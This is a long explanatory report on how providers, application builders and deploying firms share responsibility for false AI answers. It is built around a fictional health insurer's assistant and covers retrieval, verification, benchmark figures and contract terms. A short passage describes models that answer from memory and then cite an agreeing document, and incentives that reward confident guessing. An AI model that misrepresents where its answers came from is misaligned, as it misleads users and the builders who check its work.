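# Dividing Responsibility for Factual Accuracy Between AI Model Providers and Application Builders

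## Who is involved in an AI answer, and what do grounding and verification mean?

Most companies that put an AI assistant on their website did not train the language model behind it. A language model is a program that produces text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing, and training a good one takes far more money and computing power than an insurer or a shop would spend on an assistant. A small number of AI companies therefore train general models and sell access to them. Other firms build products with those models, and businesses buy the products. When such an assistant gives a customer a false answer, several companies helped produce it, and it is often unclear which of them should have prevented or caught the mistake.

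That question has a technical part (who could have stopped the error?) and a legal part (who had a duty to stop it, and who bears the loss?). Both depend on how an answer is produced, which is easiest to follow in a single case, such as the fictional one below.

A health insurer wants an assistant on its website that tells customers what their policies cover. A small software firm builds it, using a model rented from a large AI company. The insurer used to pay for ten physiotherapy sessions a year without conditions, but since January it has required a doctor's referral. In March a customer without a referral asks the assistant, "Does my policy cover physiotherapy?" The assistant replies that the policy covers ten sessions a year. The customer books them, and the insurer rejects the claim.

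### The four parties

The model provider is the AI company that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes these companies as offering their models as standalone products or through an API (application programming interface), the connection over which one program sends requests to another. Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

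The software firm is the application builder. It takes someone else's model and adds instructions, data, checks and an interface. When it adds very little, people in the industry call the product a wrapper. Researchers often call an application builder a "downstream developer". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term only for developers who modify a model, which includes building software scaffolding around it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to any developer whose product uses or integrates a model that others created. The software firm that supplies the insurer fits both definitions.

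The insurer is the deploying company, which provides the finished product to customers or staff. The user, here the customer, types the question and reads the answer. The meaning of "deployer" varies in the literature. In the EU AI Act, it means a business in the insurer's position, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Reed, Austria and colleagues, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), use it for the application builder and call a company like the insurer the "user."

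### One question, from the customer and back

The question first reaches the insurer's website. The insurer controls this page. It chose to put an assistant there, wrote the text that introduces it, and can remove it. It also holds the customer's record and the current policy terms, which determine the right answer. The customer sees a text box under the insurer's logo and usually cannot tell which other companies are involved.

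The website passes the question to the builder's software. Before the model runs, that software searches a collection of policy documents the insurer supplied and picks out the few passages that best match the question, a step called retrieval. The builder decides how to cut the documents into passages, how the search ranks them, and whether the search accounts for the customer's plan. If the builder keeps logs, it can see which passages came back, but not that the insurer rewrote its terms in January and nobody sent over the new file.

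Next the software combines the builder's instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's question into one block of text. The instructions, which the customer never sees, might tell the model to answer only from the passages and to say so when they contain no answer. (Declining to answer, or admitting ignorance, is called abstention.) The software then sends the block to the provider over the API.

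The provider controls the model's training, the version that runs today, and some standing rules that no builder can override. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" with the provider's rules on top, the builder's instructions below them and the user's wishes at the bottom. The parties do not fully see one another's layers, and most providers keep their system-level instructions confidential, so the builder writes "answer only from the passages" without knowing everything else that steers the model. The provider's machines process the old physiotherapy clause, but the provider cannot tell that it is out of date, because nothing in the clause marks it as such and the provider has no copy of the insurer's new terms.

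The reply travels back the same way. The builder's software can compare it with the passages, attach a link to the source, or block it. The insurer's page then displays any reply that isn't blocked. Nobody at the insurer reads the reply before the customer does, although the insurer can read chat transcripts afterward. Hiring software often works differently. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) follows a similar chain from the model provider to a human resources department, which sees the system's output before telling the applicant its decision.

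Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party involved in a system such as a customer-service chatbot can generally see and control only the components it manages. Because the components affect one another, testing the model alone can miss failures that appear only in combination, while testing the finished product may reveal a failure but not its cause. Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, the software around it can stay closed.

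Each party's knowledge depends on its place in the supply chain. According to Reed and colleagues, model providers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. Application builders are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur. The deploying company understands that setting best but may never hear about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, to describe how firms see little of the chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. The insurer has a contract with the software firm but not with the AI company, so it may not know whose model it depends on, or that the provider switched to a newer version last week.

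### When one firm holds several roles

The four parties are roles, and a single company can fill more than one. An insurer with its own engineers might build the assistant in-house, which makes it both application builder and deploying company. A provider that runs its own chatbot holds every role except the user's. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's rules for its models, refers to ChatGPT as a first-party deployment for this reason. If the customer had asked ChatGPT about physiotherapy, OpenAI would have trained the model, built the product and offered it to the public. Google holds the same roles for AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results.

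When only one company is involved, it is clear which company let the error through, though engineers still need to find out which component failed. A court ruling or an error study about ChatGPT therefore does not apply directly to the insurer's assistant, where three companies share the work and any of them might deny that the faulty part was its own.

### Hallucination, grounding and verification

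A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report* uses similar wording, but *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a working definition. The definition it proposes relies on a human expert's judgment and covers only statements made without qualifying language, so it would exclude a suitably hedged guess.

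It is more useful to classify hallucinations by what they conflict with. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict knowledge about the world or are unsupported by it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material given to the model. The insurer's assistant would produce a factuality hallucination if it described physiotherapy as a kind of surgery, and a faithfulness hallucination if it promised twenty sessions when the retrieved passage allowed ten.

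Grounding means tying the model's answer to identified source material, such as the insurer's policy documents. This is usually done through retrieval. Without the retrieved passages, the model could only draw on whatever its training text contained about health insurance in general. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, explains that developers introduced retrieval to reduce hallucination, but that it does not eliminate the problem. The search may return passages that are on topic but do not answer the question, two documents may conflict, or the model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a long input.

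Verification is a separate step in which software or a person checks an answer against evidence before anyone relies on it. A product can ground its answers without verifying any of them, even if it puts a link under each one. Suppose the builder did have the January terms, and the retrieved passage allowed "ten sessions a year after referral by a doctor." A reply of "ten sessions a year" with a link to that page looks well sourced, but it omits the referral requirement, which is the part that mattered to this customer. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) studies such errors in AI search. It grades each cited sentence on a five-level scale because a choice between "supported" and "unsupported" hides cases where a claim appears in the source but the answer drops a critical qualifier.

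Citations can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes models that produce an answer from their training and then attach a document that happens to agree. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model works with retrieved passages.) In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page that confirms it. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the page. This hardly matters for one correct answer, but it matters a good deal to a builder who treats the links as proof that the model is using the documents, since the next answer from memory may be wrong.

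The user would struggle to catch any of this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 2.66 percent of the claims it checked contradicted a source cited to support them, and someone who reads only the summary would not see the contradiction.

### A faithful answer can be false

An answer is faithful if the source supports it, and true if it describes the world accurately. The two usually go together, which makes them easy to confuse. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions from company documents, scores faithfulness and correctness separately. A response can count as faithful but incorrect if, for example, it honestly reports that evidence is missing when the question did have an answer. The reverse happens when a response gives the right value along with unsupported claims.

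In a plainer case, the builder's collection for the insurer's assistant still holds last year's policy document, which grants ten physiotherapy sessions without conditions. The search finds that clause, and the model reproduces it accurately. The answer is faithful to the document, but it has been false since January. Software that compares the reply with the retrieved passage will approve it, because the two match. Only a comparison with the current terms, which the insurer holds, would expose the error. If anything, the link to an official policy document makes the problem worse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that retrieved documents can lend an answer authority even when the evidence is weak or outdated.

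Whether this counts as a hallucination depends partly on the definition. It does on a broad one, because the statement is false and the assistant presented it as fact, but the model did exactly what the builder instructed. The customer could have seen the same sentence because the model dropped the referral condition from a current document, or because the search found nothing and the model filled the gap with what insurers typically offer. The customer cannot tell which of these happened, but each has a different remedy, and the company best placed to apply it also differs.

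### Three senses of "responsible"

Calling a company responsible for a false answer can mean that it could have prevented the error, that it was obliged to prevent it, or that it has to pay for the consequences. A company can be responsible in one sense but not the others.

The insurer could have prevented the error from the outdated document by sending the new file, and the builder could have prevented it by programming its software to ignore documents from an earlier policy year. The provider could have done very little, though it could have done more if the fault had been a dropped condition. Whether a party was obliged to prevent the error depends mainly on the contracts and the law. If the contract leaves it to the insurer to keep the documents current, the builder may have been able to prevent the error without being obliged to. The party that has to pay may also not be the one that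 failed to meet its obligation. For example, the insurer might have to honor the ten sessions even if the builder had promised to refresh the files every night and forgot.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a finer scheme, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that distinguishes causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. Being obliged to prevent an error falls under role-responsibility, and having to pay falls under liability. Ability is used to test whether a duty is appropriate, because a duty should be practically achievable given what the actor can do and the support it has. The scheme does not treat ability as a separate sense of responsibility.

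Porter and colleagues deliberately define causation broadly. A company counts as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By that standard, the insurer that left the old file in place, the builder whose search returned it and the provider whose model turned it into a confident sentence all caused the customer's loss. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for liability, so proof that a company's component contributed to the error does not alone show that the company should pay.

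### The vocabulary of liability

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harms through existing rules on contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation, as SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

Fault liability requires showing that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. Its main form in common-law countries such as England and the United States is negligence. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty.

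Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may have to compensate an injured person even if the maker was careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this liability to the makers of defective software and components.

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. If the software firm had indemnified the insurer against customers' claims over wrong answers, the insurer could require the firm to cover the physiotherapy bill.

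Recourse is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party. This right can come from an indemnity, another contract term or the general law, so an insurer without an indemnity may still have a claim against the software firm.

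## Which factual errors can the model provider prevent, and which can the application builder?

Sorting the assistant's false answers by cause shows which company could have prevented each one.

The model may have learned something false in training, or never learned the fact at all. Such errors are easy to measure with software packages, since a recommended package either exists or doesn't. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 replies from each of five models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.6 percent, so the rate improved little in two years, although the five models in the 2026 paper were mostly small or older ones.

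Other errors begin outside the model. The search may return the clause on dental care when the customer asked about physiotherapy, or it may find the right clause in last year's policy. The builder's instructions can also cause errors, since a model told to answer every coverage question "yes" or "no" cannot mention a doctor's referral. Sometimes everything the model receives is correct, but its answer still departs from it.

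| Cause | Example from the insurer's assistant | Who can fix the cause | Who else can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing knowledge in the model | The search finds nothing, and the model describes what insurers usually offer | Provider, through training | Builder, by supplying documents and blocking unsupported replies |
| Failed retrieval | The current clause is in the collection, but the search misses it | Builder | Provider, by training the model to abstain |
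| Wrong or stale source | The collection holds last year's terms | Insurer, by sending the new file; builder, by filtering out old ones | Almost nobody |
| Departure from a good source | The reply drops the referral condition | Provider, through training | Builder, by comparing the reply with the passage |
| Misleading instruction | The builder demands a bare "yes" or "no" | Builder | Provider, by documenting how the model treats instructions |

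Causes also combine, and a product with retrieval can still invent facts, as a clinic's chatbot in the German city of Hamm did.

### Missing evidence and misused evidence

A retrieval product can give a wrong answer because the search missed the evidence or because the model mishandled it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, introduced a way to tell these apart. It defines retrieved text as sufficient if the text contains enough information to construct a plausible answer to the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" error for missing web pages its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what the error means is on topic but insufficient.

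Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages. Five models then answered the questions, and the researchers sorted the replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Wrong, with sufficient evidence | Answered anyway, with insufficient evidence | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
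| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 46.2% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 38.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 50.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 26.9% | 71% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 44.2% | 78% |

The models date from 2024 and the sample is small, so the ranking is of little use to a builder today, but the split between sufficient and insufficient evidence is still useful. Every model made mistakes even when it had sufficient evidence, so a builder with a perfect search engine would still have shipped false answers. When the evidence was insufficient, every model answered at least a quarter of the questions, and four of the five got most of those answers wrong.

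Adding documents can make a model less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions when it had no documents and 52 percent when it had some. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 percent to 18.6 percent. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly without documents and 66.1 percent with insufficient documents. So a builder who adds an incomplete document collection can cause a model to answer falsely when it would otherwise have abstained. The builder's search and the provider's training both contribute to that error.

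Blocking every reply that lacks sufficient evidence would also block many correct answers. On larger public question sets, the strongest models correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions for which they had too little evidence, sometimes from memory and sometimes because a passage supplied half of what they needed. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate and made the product abstain below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the product did answer by 2 to 10 percent.

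They also tried to train Mistral 7B, a model with downloadable weights, to abstain by replacing a fifth of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know." After this training, abstentions on one question set fell from 11.8 percent to about 2 percent, and wrong answers rose from 59 percent to about 75 percent. This was a short training run on one small model, but it suggests that a builder who has the weights can't easily fix a model's tendency to guess.

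Sufficient evidence can also be false. The definition includes passages that give a wrong answer, because software running in a live product has no list of correct answers to check them against. Last year's physiotherapy clause would count as sufficient because it answers the customer's question completely.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because of how companies train and score them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

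In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used to classify a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold and as an error otherwise. The model is fairly likely to produce the false statements that end up above the threshold. From this they prove that the rate of errors in generated text is at least about twice the rate of classification mistakes, minus two corrections that are usually small.

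The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't help predict their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors. One insurer's referral rule is a similar fact, since it may appear in the training text once or never, and it can change in January. A provider can't reliably train such facts into a model, so the builder has to supply them.

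The second stage refines the model and could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know" always favors guessing, because a guess has some chance of earning the point. They examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit.

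They propose stating a confidence target in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, or three points when t is 0.75. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering then earns an average of p − 3(1 − p) points, which is more than zero only when p exceeds 0.75.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive on 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard to four models. The model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also removed some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent, so the safer version looks worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When a point was deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.43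 to 0.52. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the results of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

The experiment shows that a useful safeguard lowers accuracy scores. It does not show that providers have rejected safeguards for this reason, and they can choose to optimize for something else. A builder can also run the two-answer safeguard itself or tell the model how serious an error would be. The models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, but not enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four would have scored better by never answering.

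OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Application builders can therefore look for a model that readily abstains.

### How often current models get facts wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures recall and guessing separately. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in late 2026, answering 68 percent of questions correctly. The hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or an abstention, on the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent. A builder who picks the model with the best recall may therefore not get the one that guesses least. For the insurer's assistant, which has documents to work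 from, a low hallucination rate probably matters more than recall.

Providers publish hallucination rates too, but these depend on how the company runs the test. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported rate fell from 4.2 to 2 percent during launch day. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the models' performance.

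Web search reduces hallucinations a great deal, but unevenly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and required citations in all but programming. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0 to 30.2 percent. GPT-5.2's average rate in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before replying, fell from 53.8 to 38.2 percent, but its rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5 to 35.6 percent.

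These rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose obscure topics and counted a claim as hallucinated if either its reference was wrong or the cited source did not support it, so even a true claim with a bad citation counted. Their breakdown by error type is more useful to a builder than the totals. On research questions, search reduced Opus 4.5's wrong references from 38.6 to 7.0 percent of claims, but 29.5 percent still included content that the cited source didn't support. For GPT-5.2 thinking, wrong references fell to 6.4 percent and unsupported content remained at 51.6 percent. A reader who clicks a link will usually find a real document, but that is weak evidence that the claim citing it is right.

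Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports a similar gain from search on Google's FACTS benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 percent from memory and 73.2 percent with search. Gemini 3 Pro gained less, rising from 76.4 percent to 83.8 percent.

The insurer's assistant doesn't search the web, so tests with supplied documents are closer to its situation, and error rates are much lower in several of these tests. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases and reported what they found. For most models, no reported findings contained facts unsupported by the data, and for the rest, under 5 percent did. In one recurring error, a search command had cut off a patient's medication list in hospital records, and the models added drugs that usually go with the diagnosis. An insurance assistant could make the same kind of error if it receives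 only half a clause.

Results are worse when the question has no answer in the documents. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for a figure missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented one, while GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 percent. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models with downloadable weights about facts that a document collection contained and facts it did not. Llama-3.1-70B answered 86.3 percent of the questions about included facts correctly, but it invented answers to 38.8 percent of the questions about absent facts. GLM-4.5 did so for 2.1 percent. A builder who tests only with questions the policy documents can answer will miss this difference.

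Even good models also repeat errors from their sources. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave four leading models search results containing a wrong answer, and the models adopted it in 49 to 59 percent of cases. On questions they had answered correctly without search, they abandoned the right answer 33 to 40 percent of the time. The risk is higher for the insurer's customers, because the model has no independent knowledge of the January terms to check an old document against.

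### Checks the builder can add

Before the model answers, the builder can filter out documents from earlier policy years, confirm the customer's plan, and test whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. It can also tell the model to use only those passages and to say when they are insufficient. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attributes faithfulness scores of about 0.90 out of 1 to such an instruction. This is an inference, based on the scores having barely changed when the search method did.

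The builder can require the model to cite a passage for each claim and quote the words it relies on. Ordinary software then searches the passage for that exact quotation. This step is necessary because, as *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, a model's quotation is not guaranteed to be continuous text from the source. The search takes little computation and catches invented quotations, but it does not catch a real quotation that omits a condition, such as one that stops just before "after referral by a doctor."

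For that the builder needs a second model to test the claims. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The software splits the reply into separate claims, such as "the policy covers physiotherapy" and "the limit is ten sessions a year."
2. It pairs each claim with the passage cited for it, including the text around the quotation.
3. The second model judges whether the passage supports the claim as worded and whether the reply omits a condition.
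4. The software sends the reply, returns it to the first model for correction, or replaces it with an abstention.

Fan and colleagues compared a checker of this general kind with two postgraduate students, who judged more than 120 claims drawn from ten replies. The checker agreed with the students' consensus 97.0 percent of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9 percent of the time on whether the source supported the content. SAFE, an older method that reads only search-result snippets, reached 81.8 percent on content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of content judgments, so some of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard to judge. The agreement rates also don't show how many errors the checker missed or how many good claims it rejected.

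The second model should also require support for each claim and reject a reply that has none. In the biomedical study, the automatic faithfulness score rose to 0.978 when the model had no documents, because the scoring tool looked for contradictions with the supplied text and there was no text to contradict. If the insurer's builder used that test, a failed search could produce a near-perfect score.

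Rules suit facts that have a fixed value. The insurer can store the number of physiotherapy sessions, the referral requirement and the start date of the customer's plan in a database that it keeps current. The software looks them up and inserts them into a sentence that a person has approved, while the model only identifies what the customer wants to know. This can prevent errors caused by an outdated document, because the value comes from the database instead. It won't help with an unusual question that nobody wrote a rule for.

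People can review replies before they go out when automatic checks can't settle them or when more than a certain amount of money is at stake. They can also read a sample afterward, which is too late to help the customers who received those replies but helps the builder find recurring errors. Reading every reply is slow. The two students needed around ten hours to check those ten replies, although they were working through academic papers, and an insurance employee with the policy open would be much quicker.

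### Checks that cloud companies sell

Builders don't have to write every check themselves. Google, which provides both models and cloud services, turned the research on sufficient context into products. Rashtchian and Juan describe a tool in Google's Vertex AI that reorders retrieved passages by their relevance to the question.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a newer product that breaks a question into parts, searches for each one, drafts an answer and then checks whether the passages cover everything the user asked. If something is missing, the system writes a new search for it. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes." It correctly answered 90.1 percent of 824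 multi-step questions while choosing among four document collections. That figure covers the whole system, and the announcement gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the checking step.

The original research does allow a calculation for two earlier sufficiency checkers. Joren and colleagues tested them on the same 115 labeled pairs, and their figures imply these counts:

| Checker | Misses: insufficient evidence passed as sufficient | False alarms: sufficient evidence rejected |
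|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 4 of 53 (8%) | 4 of 62 (6%) |
| FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model | 10 of 53 (19%) | 4 of 62 (6%) |

Both checkers examined difficult pairs, and newer models may do better. Still, the cheaper one missed more than twice as many gaps as the other, and a builder would not learn that from its overall accuracy of 88 percent. The builder still has to switch on whichever tool it rents, choose what happens to a rejected reply, and test the result on its own documents.

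### The insurer's errors in numbers

A simple formula shows how the two companies' efforts combine. Let m be the share of questions for which the evidence is missing, g the share of those that the model answers anyway, and w the share of those answers that are wrong. Let u be the error rate when the evidence is good. Then:

error rate = m × g × w + (1 − m) × u

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurer's assistant lacks the evidence for 8 percent of questions (m = 0.08), answers 60 percent of those anyway (g = 0.6) and gets half of these answers wrong (w = 0.5). When it has good evidence, it is wrong 2 percent of the time (u = 0.02). In 10,000 questions, it makes 240 errors without the evidence and 184 with good evidence, for a total of 424.

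| Change | Errors from missing evidence | Errors despite good evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 184 | 424 |
| Builder halves m with better retrieval | 120 | 192 | 312 |
| Provider halves g with better training | 120 | 184 | 304 |
| Both | 60 | 192 | 252 |

The two improvements prevent 112 and 120 errors separately but only 172 together, because they affect many of the same questions. Better retrieval also moves 400 questions into the group with good evidence. The model gets 2 percent of those wrong, which accounts for the extra eight errors in that column. The labels "builder" and "provider" are approximate, since the builder can also lower g through its instructions.

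A check on finished replies can prevent more errors than either improvement. If it catches 70 percent of the original 424 errors, 127 remain, about half as many as after both improvements. But the check also blocks some correct answers. If it blocks 5 percent of the 9,256 in this example, it withholds about 460 good replies to stop 297 bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the customer gets instead. If a blocked reply leads to an employee with the right answer, the customer loses a few minutes.

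The result depends heavily on u. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 14 percent of hard questions wrong even when given sufficient evidence. If u were that high, the assistant would make nearly 1,300 errors despite good evidence, and improving retrieval would make little difference until the builder changed models or checked the replies.

Errors from stale documents should be counted separately. If 1 percent of questions retrieved a clause that the insurer had since replaced, and the old clause gave the wrong answer each time, the assistant would make roughly 100 more errors. Checking its answers against the retrieved passage would not catch any of them.

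### When the provider changes the model

A builder tests one combination of model, instructions, documents and checks. When the provider replaces the model, the test results are from an earlier version of the product, even if the builder hasn't changed its own code.

Newer models are often more accurate overall, but the gains vary by subject. Fan and colleagues found that, with thinking mode off, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5's on medical guidelines but only 6 points lower on legal cases. Changing a setting can also have mixed effects. Turning on thinking in GPT-5.2 lowered the legal rate by 13 points but raised the medical rate by about one.

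A newer model can also guess more than the one it replaces. GLM-4.5 invented answers to 2.1 percent of questions about absent facts, while the later GLM-4.6 did so for 9.7 percent. Switching between two models in the same family carries a similar risk. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, which adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, but its hallucination rate is 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A builder that switched from Argon to Carbon because of the net score might not notice this difference until customers got answers to questions that Argon had declined.

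A builder's checks can become less reliable when a model changes. The builder may have set its abstention threshold using the old model's confidence estimates, and the new model's may run higher. The new model might mark quotations differently, so the software no longer finds them. If the builder also rents the second model that tests the claims, that model can change on a different date from the first.

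Some providers let builders request a dated version of a model, such as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o that Joren and colleagues used. This gives builders time to rerun their tests before switching to a newer version. Checking whether old and new replies have similar wording is a poor substitute for those tests, because it can miss differences that people notice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that automatic similarity scores understated the differences in fidelity that human evaluators saw between models by a factor of up to 28.

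For the insurer's assistant, the test set should include questions with known answers under the current terms, questions whose answers depend on a condition such as the referral, and questions that can't be answered from the documents. The unanswerable questions would reveal a change in g. If a new version raised g from 0.6 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, errors would rise from 424 to 544 in 10,000, but a test set with only answerable questions would show no change.

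## What do providers' contracts and usage policies ask of application builders?

Before the software firm could build the insurer's assistant, it had to accept the model provider's terms. At OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, these consist of a contract covering payment, promises and liability, and a usage policy listing forbidden uses and the precautions that sensitive uses require. The contract requires customers to follow the policy, so a builder that ignores the policy also breaks the contract.

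OpenAI's Services Agreement, which covers businesses that use its API, has a May 2025 version number. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, add rules for particular products and override the agreement where the two conflict. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists June 17, 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's Commercial Terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026.

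### Who has to check the answers

OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating whether it is accurate and appropriate for the customer's purpose. The customer is the company that accepted the agreement, here the software firm. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which are undated but appear to be older, had similar wording but added that evaluation includes human review "as appropriate." The 2025 clause doesn't mention human review, but the practical difference is small because the older wording also let the builder decide when review was appropriate.

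An earlier version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the customer responsible for deciding, before it uses or shares outputs, whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it also requires the customer to notify its own users that factual statements in the output may be false, incomplete, misleading or out of date, and that they should not rely on those statements without checking them. This requirement was in the commercial terms by April 2024 and was still in Anthropic's terms for schools in July 2026.

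Some software firms pass the warning on to buyers in their own contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements in which the buyer accepts Anthropic's terms and acknowledges a nearly identical warning. If the insurer had signed such an agreement, it would have accepted that the assistant's factual statements need independent checking, while its website invited customers to ask the assistant what their policies cover.

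### What OpenAI promises, and how much it would pay

OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation. Otherwise it provides them "as is," and it expressly declines to guarantee that customer content will be accurate. The older terms define customer content as both input and output, so the disclaimer covers the model's answers.

The warranty could help a builder if a documented feature did not work, but it is much less likely to help with a false answer. Suppose the software firm chose GPT-6 Astra because of the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement, and the model then hallucinated more often than that. The firm would have to show that the announcement counts as documentation and that the accuracy disclaimer doesn't defeat its claim.

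The agreement also lets OpenAI update its services. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. A new model version that answers more questions it should decline might not count as a material reduction, because it still does everything the old one did.

OpenAI promises customers more on security than on accuracy. It commits to specified security measures, provides an independent auditor's report once a year on request, and lets customers end the contract if an update materially weakens those measures. Builders get no such report on accuracy, although OpenAI makes them solely responsible for evaluating it.

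Even a successful claim might recover little, because the agreement limits each party's total liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event that led to the claim. The limit has exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees. The agreement also excludes most indirect losses, such as lost profits.

The cap is low because model fees are small compared with the losses a wrong answer can cause. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 questions a year at three cents each, both invented figures, so the firm pays OpenAI $300. At the error rate calculated earlier, 424 of the answers are wrong. If only 40 of them each cost someone $500, the losses total $20,000, but the firm could normally recover at most $300 from OpenAI.

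### Copyright claims and claims of falsehood

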